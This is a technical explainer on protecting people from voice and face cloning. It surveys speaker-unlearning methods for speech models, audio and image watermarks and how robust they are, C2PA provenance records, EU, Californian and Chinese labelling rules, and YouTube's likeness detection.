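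The method needs both the original and the edited weights. If a company erases people before it first releases a model and never publishes the earlier version, outsiders have no original weights to subtract. Later requests are harder to keep secret, because outsiders can compare each updated release with the last. The company could erase some decoy names along with the real ones, though this would make the model somewhat worse at drawing everyone else. It could also combine the erasures with a larger retraining of the model, which would probably make the changes harder to separate, but the people being erased would wait longer for protection.

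## Blocking chosen speakers in voice models

Erasing an actor from an image model mostly means breaking the link between a name and a face. Zero-shot voice models have no such link, because the user supplies a recording of the voice along with the text. Speaker unlearning means changing or steering a voice model so that it will not imitate a chosen speaker. In their 2025 work on the problem, Kim and colleagues trained a model from scratch without any recordings of ten people and then used it to clone them. The clones had an average similarity of 0.687 to the real speakers, compared with 0.708 for a model that had trained on all ten.

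Developers therefore have to train the model to treat certain recordings differently, even though it can still extract everything it needs to copy the voice. Crude versions of this training badly damage the model's speech. When Kim and colleagues simply rewarded the model for moving away from its usual output on the ten people, similarity fell to 0.179, but speech recognition software got 47 per cent of the words wrong, apparently because the model had learned to produce noise.

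### Teacher-Guided Unlearning

The method that worked, Teacher-Guided Unlearning (TGU), relies on a quirk of VoiceBox, a speech model designed at Meta. VoiceBox receives a text and a recording with a part missing, and fills the gap in the same voice. If it receives only the text, it still speaks, in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from. TGU uses those random voices as training targets:

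1. The developer keeps the original model as a teacher and makes a copy, the student.
2. The teacher receives a sentence without any recording and speaks it in a random voice.
3. The student receives the same sentence with a recording of a person to be forgotten. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its output matches the teacher's speech.
4. For everyone else, the student repeats VoiceBox's original exercise, filling gaps in real recordings in the speaker's own voice.
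5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat with a new random voice each time. About a fifth of the examples come from people to be forgotten.

Training minimises

λ·R + (1 − λ)·F

where R is the student's error on the retained speakers' real recordings, F is its error against the teacher's random-voice speech, and λ is 0.2.

The targets are random because a predictable change to a voice can be reversed. If the model always lowered a forgotten person's pitch, a user could raise it again. Training also needs a different voice saying the same sentence with the same timing. Such recordings hardly exist, so the teacher supplies them. Kim and colleagues' simpler alternative, Sample-Guided Unlearning (SGU), joins a forgotten person's clip to a stranger's clip and trains the model to continue in the stranger's voice.

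The table gives results for ten forgotten speakers and for speakers who were not in the training data. "Words wrong" is the word error rate, measured with speech recognition software.

| Model | Forgotten: similarity | Forgotten: words wrong | Others: similarity | Others: words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | 2.1% | 0.649 | 2.1% |
| Retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 2.2% | 0.643 | 2.3% |
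| SGU | 0.194 | 2.5% | 0.523 | 2.6% |
| TGU | 0.169 | 2.4% | 0.631 | 2.5% |

Real recordings of two different people had an average similarity score of 0.09 on the same software, and a quarter of the pairs scored above 0.17. A TGU clone of a forgotten person therefore resembles them about as much as a stranger with a somewhat similar voice would. Twenty-five listeners also heard little resemblance, rating it 1.28 out of 5, compared with 4.44 for the original model's clones.

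TGU also worked for a speaker absent from the training data, cutting similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. It could therefore help someone like Steve Moser, the sheriff's officer, whom concept erasure could not help.

### Measuring randomness

Low similarity doesn't reveal whether the substitute voices follow a pattern, so Kim and colleagues devised another metric, spk-ZRF (speaker zero retrain forgetting). For each test sentence, they generate one clip from the unlearned model, using the person's recording, and one from the original model, using only the text. They convert both clips to speaker embeddings, a and b, and rescale each embedding so that its numbers are positive and add up to 1. The score is

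1 − average of JSD(a, b)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they are identical. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the model's voices for forgotten people are as random as the voices it produces without a recording.

TGU raised the score for forgotten people from 0.846 to 0.871 and left it at 0.857 for the others. The differences are small, and even a model that clones people faithfully scores 0.846. The metric also compares only one pair of clips at a time, so it doesn't directly measure variety. A model that gave every forgotten person the same very average voice might score well.

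### Steering the model as it speaks

In *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, Lee, Shin and Lee (2026) present TruS, a method that changes a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers while it generates speech) but not its weights. They use F5-TTS, an open-weight model.

TruS first records the activations for 30 ordinary speakers and averages them. Let P be that average at some layer and moment, and X the activations when the reference is a recording of someone who has opted out. The direction that sets this person apart is

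S = (X − P) / ‖X − P‖

and the software replaces X with

X′ = X − α·(X·S)·S

Setting α to 1 would remove all of X's component in the direction S. Lee and colleagues use 1.2, which leaves a component a fifth of the original size pointing the opposite way. They intervene only in the layers and at the moments where the person differs enough from the average, because correcting every layer made more words unintelligible.

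The method needs one utterance from each person and no training, so a service could act on a request immediately. But it reduced similarity by only about 27 per cent, from 0.657 to 0.477 for people in the training data and from 0.668 to 0.488 for people outside it. TGU reduced similarity by about three quarters on VoiceBox. The two teams used different verification networks, and Lee and colleagues give no score for pairs of different speakers on theirs, so it is hard to tell how recognisable a voice at 0.48 would be.

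They also tried TGU on F5-TTS, where it did worse than TruS. After 430 hours of training on two graphics processors, similarity was still 0.510 for the forgotten people and had fallen from 0.678 to 0.549 for everyone else. Researchers seldom tune a rival's method as carefully as their own, but the gap is large enough to suggest that TGU's success depends partly on VoiceBox.

Someone running F5-TTS at home can leave TruS out, because it is a separate step during generation. TruS is therefore similar to the blocked-voice lists of hosted services, except that it returns altered speech instead of a refusal. Every downloaded copy of a model changed by TGU keeps the change, but people can still use a version published earlier, as they can with erased image models.

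### One, fifteen and a hundred speakers

*Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) compared both kinds of protection on longer lists, using the open-weight model StyleTTS2. "Poisoning" here means training a model so that it fails on chosen voices.

Their filter compares each reference recording with recordings of the listed people. If the similarity exceeds 0.86, it swaps in somebody else's recording before the model sees it. They also simulated a perfect filter, which always knows who is on the list. Among the methods that change weights, they adapted TGU and added their own Encoder-Guided Poisoning (EGP), which uses another speaker's real voice representation as the target instead of the teacher's output. A stronger version of EGP adds a penalty whenever the model is given a listed speaker:

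max(0, ‖z − r‖² − ‖z − f‖² + m)

Here z is the voice representation the model produces, r is the substitute speaker's representation, and f is a listed speaker's representation. The penalty is zero only when z is closer to r than to f by at least the margin m.

The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen clone of an unlisted person is more faithful than a randomly chosen clone of a listed person. A value of 0.5 means that the protection makes no distinction between the two groups, and 1 means that the unlisted person's clone is always more faithful.

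| Method | 1 speaker | 15 speakers | 100 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Similarity filter | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Perfect filter | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| TGU, adapted | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| EGP | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| EGP with penalty | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.64 |

With one speaker listed, the penalty gave excellent separation, but the word error rate of speech recognition on clones of that person rose from 2.7 to 7.9 per cent. With 100 speakers, no method that changed the weights worked well. EGP's clones of listed people had a similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.83 for everyone else.

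The result for 15 speakers is harder to judge. An earlier abstract by Trachu, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2026) called it "strong privacy". On this verifier, unprotected clones score 0.88, and the perfect filter's clones, which imitate someone else entirely, score 0.63. EGP's 0.74 is a little over halfway from the first score to the second. The revised paper is more cautious and adds that the worst cases remain unsolved, because the average clone was still very similar (0.91) to at least one other person on the list. But the perfect filter also has 0.91, even though its substitute voices come from people outside the list, so the figure probably reflects how similar this verifier rates many voices more than any failure to forget.

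Lertpetchpun and colleagues attribute the collapse at 100 listed people to crowding, since pushing a voice away from one listed person pushes it towards another. Kim and colleagues saw no such decline on VoiceBox between one speaker and ten, but they did not test more than ten. People outside the training data were slightly easier to block than people in it. For lists of 15, the best AUC was 0.81 for people outside the data and 0.77 for people in it.

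### Requests that arrive one after another

All these tests assume that all removal requests arrive at once. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference*, applied TGU to one request at a time. The first speaker's similarity score fell from 0.721 to 0.164, but rose back to 0.612 after they unlearned a second speaker. After a third request, the second speaker's score rose back to 0.546.

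This happens because the part of the training that preserves quality for everyone else rewards the model for copying voices in general. Once the first person's recordings are gone, nothing in the training marks that person as an exception. A company could include all the earlier recordings in each new round, but then it would have to keep the voice data of the people who had asked to be forgotten.

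The researchers' own method, CORTIS, avoids this with two restrictions on each update. It first scores every weight by how much it matters for forgetting the new speaker, divided by how much it matters for anyone else, including people forgotten earlier. Only the top 30 per cent may change. The method also keeps a record, U, of the main directions in which the weights moved during earlier requests. From each proposed change d it removes the part that lies along those directions:

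d′ = d − U·Uᵀ·d

After three requests, the forgotten speakers scored 0.172, 0.148 and 0.124. Without the second restriction, the first two had risen back to 0.334 and 0.397. With it, all the forgotten speakers still scored below 0.2 after five requests. The score for cloning other people fell from 0.649 to 0.527, which is still above the 0.46 that the researchers treat as failure. Five requests are too few to tell whether that decline would level off.

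CORTIS doesn't need the earlier recordings, but it stores the importance scores and directions it calculated from them. The researchers reject a competing approach partly because it keeps separate weights derived from each person's data. The same objection could apply to CORTIS's stored scores and directions, and the researchers don't report testing whether anyone could learn something about a voice from them.

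### A list for a whole country

The US Do Not Call Registry, which lets people opt out of telemarketing, gives an idea of how many might sign up for a national list of protected voices. It had 258,515,050 active registrations on 30 September 2025, according to the FTC's *2025 DNC Report to Congress*, though these are telephone numbers and some people have several. A voice list with one-thousandth as many entries would still have about 258,500, more than 2,500 times as many as the longest list in the speaker-poisoning tests.

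Time would be a problem even if quality held up. CORTIS took 3.5 hours on two data-centre processors for the third request in its sequence, compared with 29 hours for TGU. Each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so the work can't be split among many machines. At 3.5 hours per request, one model could process about 2,500 requests a year, and 258,500 would take about a century. Handling people in batches would be faster, but the methods tested on StyleTTS2 broke down at a batch of 100.

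A company would also have to start again with every new model. If it had deleted the recordings as promised, it would need to ask everyone for them a second time.

Steering scales better in this respect, because each new person adds only one entry to a store of embeddings. However, the service has to recognise the listed voices, so false matches increase as the list grows, as they do with any blocked-voice list.

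### People who sound alike

Lertpetchpun and colleagues' filter made those mistakes for almost everyone. With only one person on the list, it replaced so many other voices that the average similarity of clones of everybody else fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the level of an unrelated voice. The filter used the verification software's default threshold, and a more accurate verifier with a threshold chosen for this task would do much better. Lee and colleagues avoid the problem in their tests by steering only when the speaker really has opted out, so their claim that other people's speech is unaffected assumes perfect recognition.

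Average error rates can understate the risk of false matches when a service checks voices against a long list of blocked speakers. *Voice Biometrics Security* (2019) proposes a worst-case measure for speaker verification, in which the impostor is the closest-sounding of N people instead of a random one. The larger N is, the closer the best match is likely to be. The measure was meant for fraud, but the same effect makes a customer more likely to be mistaken for a blocked speaker as the list grows.

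Changing the weights may be more precise. Kim and colleagues selected recordings of retained speakers whose similarity to a forgotten person's recording was above 0.40, which is high for two strangers. TGU cloned these speakers almost as well as the original model did, scoring 0.622 against 0.637, while SGU scored only 0.411. This is encouraging, but the test included only ten forgotten people and did not single out siblings or professional impersonators. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that protecting one person could restrict others who sound similar.

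Google's NotebookLM turns documents into podcast-like conversations. David Greene, a former NPR host, told the Washington Post that hearing its male voice was like "listening to yourself", as TheWrap reported. Google says a paid professional actor recorded the voice, according to Android Authority's *NotebookLM under fire* (2026). If Google is right and the two men do sound alike, a block on Greene's voice could stop the actor from licensing his own.

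A hosted service can make an exception for such an actor after a live consent check, but the actor has no way to request one when the model has unlearned the voice and runs on somebody's laptop.

### The recordings needed to forget someone

Cloning a voice takes a few seconds of audio, but to make a model forget one with TGU, Kim and colleagues trained on roughly 15 of the about 20 minutes of speech they had for each person, keeping the rest for tests. To block his voice in each model, Moser would have to give its developer far more audio than the scammers needed. The developer would also need to check that the voice was his, or anyone could have a rival's voice blocked.

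TruS needs much less, only a single utterance, but the service must keep an embedding of the voice for as long as the protection lasts. With TGU, a company can delete the recordings after training, though it may need recordings again when the next request arrives.

### Fine-tuning after unlearning

Kim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could bring back forgotten voices by training the TGU model on recordings of all ten people whose voices it had unlearned. With 15 minutes of audio per person, similarity rose from 0.169 to 0.735, slightly higher than before unlearning. With one minute per person, it barely changed, at 0.162. In both cases the model lost most of its ability to clone other people's voices.

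They argue that the longer training turned the model into an ordinary speech model for those ten voices rather than restoring the original, and that an attacker could have made the same thing from another model. That is correct, but it doesn't help a radio presenter with thousands of hours of speech online. The result for one minute is more useful to private individuals. However, it comes from a single training set-up that also wrecked the rest of the model. A lighter method, such as a LoRA add-on, might do less damage and recover more of the voice.

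None of these papers tests whether erasure lasts when an unlearned model is fine-tuned on an unrelated speaker, but the experiments with successive requests suggest that a forgotten voice might return. Between the first and second requests, Kim, Kang and colleagues trained the TGU model mostly on other people's speech, and the first voice came back without anyone trying to recover it. They did not study fine-tuning attacks on CORTIS, and Lertpetchpun and colleagues leave attempts to recover a voice to future work. *ROVER*, a method for erasing several identities from generative models, is motivated by the same two weaknesses: successive erasures conflict with each other, and erasures are fragile when the model is retrained.

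## Watermarks and provenance labels

Even if a user can restore a voice that a developer has blocked, the developer can still try to make the model's output recognisable as synthetic, for example by adding a watermark, a hidden signal in the media that a detector can read. If the voicemail in Steve Moser's cloned voice had carried a watermark, police could have shown that it was synthetic and perhaps identified the service or customer account used to make it.

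They would still have had to ask Moser whether he had agreed. When a film star licenses a clone and a scammer makes another with the same software, both clones carry the same kind of mark, because the software adds it whether or not the person cloned has consented. *SpeechShield*, by Liu, Dong and colleagues, also points out that a watermark doesn't stop anyone from cloning. A missing watermark proves little, since the recording may be genuine or may come from a program that adds no mark.

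### How AudioSeal marks speech

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a widely studied watermark for speech. AudioSeal consists of two networks, a generator and a detector. The generator takes a recording s and produces a faint sound d of the same length, and the marked recording is s + d. The detector takes any recording and gives, for each sample, the probability that the mark is present there.

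The two networks train together on one-second clips of 16,000 samples:

1. The generator produces a watermark for the clip, and the software adds it.
2. The software picks five stretches of a tenth of a second. In most of them it removes the mark by putting back the original sound or substituting silence or another recording.
3. It edits the clip as a user or website might, for example by filtering it, adding noise or compressing it. Edits that confuse the detector come up more often.
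4. The detector scores every sample, and training adjusts both networks to reduce its errors.
5. Further penalties make the generator keep the watermark hard to hear.

The second step trains the detector in localisation, or finding where in a recording the mark is. The detector can then pick out a cloned sentence that someone has spliced into a genuine interview. When one second of a ten-second recording carried the mark, the overlap between the stretch the detector found and the marked stretch scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. WavMark, an earlier system that searches in one-second windows, scored 0.35.

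To keep the watermark quiet, the software splits the audio into short time segments and frequency bands, compares the loudness of the watermark and the speech in each, and penalizes the watermark mainly where it stands out most. This uses the same masking effect as the quieter protective perturbations.

AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message. The generator has two learned lists of numbers for each bit, one for 0 and one for 1. It adds the 16 lists that match the message's bits and mixes the total into its calculations. The detector has 16 extra outputs, which the software averages over the marked part of the recording.

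A 16-bit watermark can carry 65,536 different messages, which is plenty for labelling versions of a model but too few to give each customer of a large service a separate one. Mistakes also become more common as the number of possible sources grows. In a test with 10,000 possible messages and clips edited in a range of ways, San Roman and colleagues' software detected the mark and identified the right source for 56.4 per cent of clips. It identified the wrong source for 11.8 per cent of the clips in which it detected a mark, so police would need other evidence before accusing an account holder.

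### Audibility, capacity and robustness

A stronger watermark survives more editing but is easier to hear. A longer message spreads the same faint signal over more bits, so each bit is harder to read. *MelShield* (2026), which presents another audio watermark, adds security against deliberate attack to these competing aims.

AudioSeal limits the length of its message to keep the watermark hard to hear. In a listening test scored out of 100, its marked clips averaged 77 and the unmarked originals 80. In *LambdaMark*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) lengthened the message in their own watermark from 16 bits to 48. The share of bits that the detector read correctly fell from 99.9 to 98.7 per cent, and an automatic rating of sound quality fell from 4.68 to 4.06 out of 5.

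San Roman and colleagues found that an attacker with a copy of the watermark detector could make it miss most marks with little loss of sound quality, so they advise companies to keep its weights secret. But Moser, a newspaper or a bank can check a suspicious voicemail only if somebody gives them access to a detector. A company can offer access through a website without releasing the weights, but the public then depends on that company. AudioSeal's detector is available for download, so a company that wants a secret one has to train its own pair of networks.

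### How many alarms are false

San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that handles a billion audio clips a day. Its detector wrongly flags one unmarked clip in 1,000 and catches half of the marked ones. Suppose that one clip in 1,000 really carries the mark. The detector then flags 500,000 of the million marked clips, along with 999,000 of the 999 million unmarked ones. The chance that a flagged clip really carries the mark is

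500,000 / (500,000 + 999,000) ≈ 0.33

Two out of three alarms would be false, and the platform would label nearly a million unmarked recordings a day as synthetic. Such errors could help a politician who wants to disown something he really said. With a false-alarm rate of one in a million, the platform would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day, and 99.8 per cent of flagged clips would carry the mark.

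Showing that a detector is that reliable takes a large test. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, ran AudioSeal's detector on 46 unmarked clips without a single false alarm. A detector with a true false-alarm rate of 7.7 per cent would still pass that test one time in 40. They calculate that establishing a rate of one in 1,000 or lower would take 3,688 different recordings with no false alarms. A small test was enough to reveal a problem with TrustMark, a family of image watermarks, whose detectors reported a mark in 5.9 to 15.3 per cent of unmarked pictures.

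### Signed records and how files lose them

Provenance metadata is signed information about how a file was made, attached to that file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Software that follows the standard writes a record, called a manifest, of which program created the file and how it was edited afterward. The software then calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key.

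A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a watermark detector's score, because forging a signature without the secret key is practically impossible. A manifest could include a statement that the person depicted had consented. However, the signature would prove only who made that statement, and a dishonest customer can falsely claim consent in a manifest as easily as by ticking a box.

The record is also easy to lose. When a video site recompresses an upload, the data changes and the hash no longer matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that resizing a picture or taking a screenshot has the same effect, and that some platforms strip the manifest during upload. A replica can therefore lose its label as it moves between apps, without anyone trying to remove it.

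C2PA's solution is to keep a copy of the manifest in a database and use the content itself to find it. A watermark can carry the key to the database entry, or software can look up the entry using a fingerprint, a code calculated from the file that stays similar when the file changes slightly. When both methods were tested on the same altered images, at least one worked for 69 per cent of them. Adding a watermark changed fingerprints calculated under one international standard so much that 62 per cent of images no longer matched their originals, so a service that uses both methods should probably calculate the fingerprint after adding the watermark.

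### Marks added after generation

Most audio watermarks, including AudioSeal, are added after a model has generated the speech. A hosted service can watermark everything it produces, and customers cannot skip that step. A user who runs the model on their own computer can choose whether to add the watermark.

Chatterbox, an open-weight speech model from Resemble AI, applies a watermark called Perth by default, according to Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks under Speech Enhancement*. But Perth is a separate network that marks finished audio, so anyone who runs the published code can leave that step out. The default still marks the output of people who don't change it. However, Perth carries no message, so even an intact mark cannot show who made a clip.

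How well these marks survive compression depends on its format and strength. In its developers' tests, AudioSeal survived the common MP3 and AAC formats almost perfectly. *StreamMark* (2026), which introduces a competing watermark, reports that the detector read 85 per cent of AudioSeal's bits correctly after MP3 compression but only 57 per cent after Opus. Guessing would get 50 per cent. Opus is common in internet calls, an obvious place to use a cloned voice.

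Image watermarks also survive ordinary compression well. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that PixelSeal, one of the best, kept 98.8 per cent of its bits when they saved pictures as JPEG files at a medium quality setting. Cropping, which people often do to show only a face, did more damage to some other watermarks. When the researchers kept only the middle half of each picture's width and height, the bits they recovered from every version of TrustMark were no more accurate than guesses.

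Watermarks are less likely to survive when a marked recording is played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested this on nine audio watermarks, using a laptop's speaker and microphone. At half a metre, only WavMark and Timbre Watermarking remained readable. At 2.5 and 5 metres, less than 60 per cent of the bits were read correctly for most of the nine. The test used just five clips per watermark, but the drop was large. A scammer who plays a cloned voice into a telephone does much the same thing to the recording.

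A watermark can also disappear when another model regenerates the speech. Neural codecs, which compress audio with one network and rebuild it with another, keep what matters to a listener but may discard the watermark. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that AudioSeal and WavMark weaken considerably when audio passes through such codecs. *NeuMark* (2026) likewise warns that a watermark that survives ordinary editing may not survive a neural codec. Both papers propose placing the watermark in the numbers that the codec uses to represent sound, where it is more likely to survive.

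### Marks trained into the weights

A developer can remove the separate step by training the model to produce the mark itself. *The Stable Signature* (2023) showed how to do this for image generators by changing only the decoder, the part that turns a finished latent into pixels:

1. The developer chooses a signature, a fixed string of bits.
2. An encoder compresses an ordinary training picture into a latent.
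3. A copy of the decoder turns the latent back into a picture, and a separate network tries to read the signature from it.
4. Training adjusts the copy until the signature is readable, while keeping its pictures close to those of the original decoder.

Training the new decoder takes fewer than 500 pictures and one minute on a single graphics processor. Every picture that passes through it then carries the signature, including pictures that users generate at home. Because the method doesn't change the image network, pictures should still carry the signature after someone adds a new face to that network with a LoRA file.

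A user who wants unmarked pictures can also swap in an unmarked decoder, if one exists, because the decoder is a separate component, like the text encoder that some erasure methods edit. Further training can also weaken the signature. If a minute of fine-tuning is enough to add it, removing it probably doesn't take much more, and *Stable Signature is Unstable* (2024) presents a way to remove it from the model. Every copy of that decoder has the same signature, so the signature identifies the model but not who used it.

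Methods for putting watermarks in the weights of audio models are less developed. *GROOT* (2024) feeds the message into the random noise from which an audio diffusion model starts, so the mark is part of the sound from the beginning. But the model's weights stay the same, so a local user could avoid the mark by starting from ordinary noise.

Another approach is to train on marked recordings, so that the model learns to imitate the watermark. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) tested this on MusicGen. Adding an audible tone to 10 per cent of the fine-tuning data produced a detectable change in the model's output. AudioSeal's much quieter mark left a clear trace only after the researchers had applied it to the same recordings more than 25 times. If a speech model learned a mark this way, every downloaded copy of the model would carry it, though later fine-tuning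 on unmarked speech would probably weaken it.

### Marks that pass into clones

People can also watermark recordings of their own voices before publishing them. The watermark is meant to carry over into any clone, so that the person can later show which recording the clone came from. Unlike a protective perturbation, it does not make the clone less convincing.

A watermark comes closest to being evidence about consent when it carries over into a clone and shows which recordings the clone was made from. Suppose a voice actor puts one message in the demo clips on her website and a different one in the recordings she licenses for cloning. A clone with the website's message was made from a recording she never licensed. This works without the cooperation of whoever runs the cloning model, even if her voice was not in its training data.

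*Detecting Voice Cloning Attacks via Timbre Watermarking* (2023) showed that a watermark can carry over into clones from models trained on the marked recordings, with every bit still readable. Wen and colleagues later confirmed that Timbre Watermarking survives such training. But when they gave marked clips to zero-shot models as references, none of the watermarks they tested could be read from the clones more accurately than by guessing. The clone has different words and timing, so a faint pattern tied to the original sound is lost.

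*VoiceMark* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) hides a watermark meant to survive zero-shot cloning in the information that the cloning model has to copy. It uses a neural codec that describes speech in eight layers. The first layer mostly holds the words, and VoiceMark changes only the other seven, which hold the character of the voice. To imitate the effects of cloning during training, the researchers shuffled short pieces of the marked speech, silenced some and replaced others with unmarked sound.

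The table gives the percentage of bits that each detector read correctly. The last three columns are for clones that zero-shot models made from marked clips.

| Watermark | After MP3 | After a neural codec | CosyVoice clones | F5-TTS clones | MaskGCT clones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 100 | 93.6 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
| WavMark | 100 | 49.8 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Timbre | 100 | 69.6 | 49.9 | 53.9 | 52.7 |
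| VoiceMark | 97.3 | 98.5 | 96.4 | 97.9 | 95.7 |

Even when 96 per cent of the bits are decoded correctly, the few wrong ones can turn one person's message into another's. In the same study, each decoded message was compared with 100 candidates, only one of which was right. The closest match was wrong for 11 per cent of clones from CosyVoice and 14 per cent of those from MaskGCT. A register of thousands of performers would produce more errors unless the messages were longer.

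VoiceMark also reduces sound quality somewhat. On PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality that goes up to about 4.5, it scored 2.20, compared with 4.32 for AudioSeal. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) found nearly the same gap. The gap was smaller when listeners rated how similar the recordings were to the originals, with VoiceMark scoring 4.25 out of 5 and AudioSeal 4.67. Much of the loss comes from the codec itself, which scored only 2.58 on PESQ without a watermark.

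### Whether the mark survives fine-tuning

LambdaMark is a 2026 attempt to make a mark that many kinds of model will learn from recordings. One network turns a recording into a series of lists, 25 per second, that describe what is said and how it sounds. If z stands for one of these lists, the software replaces it with

z′ = z + α·m·f

Here f is a direction that depends only on the message, m is the average length of the lists in that recording, and α sets the strength of the shift. Another network turns the changed lists back into sound. The shift has the same direction throughout every recording with the same message, so a model that trains on those recordings tends to learn the shift as a feature of the speech.

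Li, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned three audio models on 2,500 watermarked clips and generated 100 new clips from each. When the fine-tuning clips came from VCTK, a collection of English speech, the detector found the watermark in 98 per cent of the clips generated by YourTTS, a speech model. For AudioLDM2, a general audio generator, it found the watermark in 96 per cent after full fine-tuning and 83 per cent after fine-tuning with LoRA. On a second collection of speech, the LoRA figure dropped to 69 per cent. None of these tests produced a false alarm.

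The mark transferred less well to Spark-TTS, which, like many current speech models, represents speech as a sequence of codes from a fixed set. Even with a stronger watermark, the detector read only about 24 of the 32 bits correctly (74 per cent). A single clip with that score would be weak evidence, because about one unmarked clip in 290 would match at least as well by chance if its bits were random.

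The same paper's comparisons with other watermarks need some caution. The researchers' detector read only 52 per cent of AudioSeal's bits in unaltered clips, while the VoiceMark team read all of them even after mild editing. The researchers probably set up AudioSeal's messages incorrectly. LambdaMark's own results don't depend on that setup.

All the clips in the fine-tuning tests carried the mark. Older, unmarked recordings are a weak point, as they are for protective perturbations, because someone could add them to the training data. The experiments with MusicGen suggest that the trace gets weaker as the marked share of that data falls.

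A watermark in someone's own recordings can also become outdated. Wen and colleagues point out that nobody can repair a watermark once the recordings are public, which is also true of protective perturbations. If the marking program is public and the message in a person's watermark becomes known, someone else could put that message into unrelated recordings and make false accusations look credible.

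### The European Union's marking duty

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark the systems' output, whether sound, pictures, video or text, so that software can recognise it as synthetic. As Kazempourradi and colleagues explain, the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, but the Act specifies no technique or threshold. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems, and an amendment gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026.

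Article 50 also requires those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, unless they are acting privately and non-professionally. Neither duty depends on whether the person shown agreed, so a properly labelled deepfake made without consent complies with Article 50.

The European Commission published a code of practice on 10 June 2026 with practical steps for meeting these duties. The code is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) predicts that it will become an important reference point for showing compliance.

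Developers of open-weight models get no general exemption, because the AI Act frees many open-source systems from its other requirements but expressly keeps Article 50 in force for them. It is less clear who counts as the provider, since the duty applies to AI systems and the Act treats a model as one component of a system. A company that publishes a speech model with a ready-made program for using it is probably providing a system, but one that publishes only the weights can argue that the duty falls on whoever builds an app with them. The Act's preamble encourages marking at the model level because that makes compliance easier for the app's developer.

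It is also unclear whether a mark that users can leave out, like Perth, is robust enough. A developer could argue that no better mark is technically feasible when other people are free to rewrite the program.

### California and China

Since 2 August 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has applied to anyone who produces a generative system that is accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly users. Images, video and audio from such a system must contain a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation. The provider must also offer users a visible label and give the public a free tool for detecting content the system generated. The tool can run on the provider's website, which fits San Roman and colleagues' advice to keep detectors secret.

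The Act has no exception for open weights, but many open-weight models will fall below the threshold, and it is hard to count the users of a file that people run at home. A provider that licenses its system must require licensees to keep the disclosure working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that a licensee has disabled it. This is workable with a few business customers but makes little sense for a model that strangers have downloaded under a licence that lets them change anything. A 2025 amendment therefore covers websites that offer models for download. From 1 January 2027, they may not knowingly make available a generative system that doesn't place the required disclosures in its output.

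China's labelling rules took effect on 1 September 2025. Services must add a label that people can see or hear, such as a spoken notice in synthetic speech, and put a hidden label identifying the service in the file's metadata. The rules encourage watermarks but do not require them. A service may omit the visible or audible label if the customer asks and accepts responsibility for labelling the file, but it must then keep a record for at least six months. Social platforms must check for the hidden labels and warn viewers when they find one.

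These duties fall on companies that offer services to the public in China, such as one that runs a model as an app. A developer that only publishes the model's weights appears to have no duty to label. The rules also forbid anyone from maliciously deleting or forging labels, or from providing tools for doing so. This ban might cover someone who distributes a copy of a speech model with its labelling step removed.

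## Finding and removing replicas after publication

Watermark detectors miss any replica made with a program that adds no watermark. Platforms can instead use likeness matching, which searches published media for a registered person's face or voice. The best-known system is YouTube's likeness detection. YouTube developed it with the Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and athletes, and began testing it in 2025.

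### How YouTube looks for a face

YouTube's help page and an explainer by Rijo (2026), *Likeness detection*, describe the process:

1. The person agrees to a biometric search and supplies a government-issued photo ID and a short video of their face. Verification can take up to five days.
2. Software turns the face video, along with images from the person's own uploads, into a template, much like the embeddings that researchers use to score replicas.
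3. Whenever someone uploads a video, the software searches it once for faces that match a template. It discards the data on all other faces.
4. Possible matches appear in a list, which the person can filter by number of views or by the size of the channel.
5. The person reviews each video. They can ask YouTube to remove it as a privacy violation, file a copyright request if it reuses their own footage, or leave it online.
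6. YouTube's staff review the removal requests and may refuse them, for example because a video is parody.

The search doesn't cover videos that were already online when the person enrolled. People can still report those, and any replica the software misses, through the ordinary privacy complaint process. Since August 2026 a match can also lead to a "likeness claim", which can block a video completely.

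YouTube opened its deepfake detection tool in October 2025 to creators who share in its advertising revenue. In March 2026 it added a pilot group of politicians, officials and journalists, and in April it added entertainers, who don't need a YouTube account. All creators aged 18 and over became eligible in May, though not in every country. Bell (2026) reports in *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection* that people can now sign up in the mobile app.

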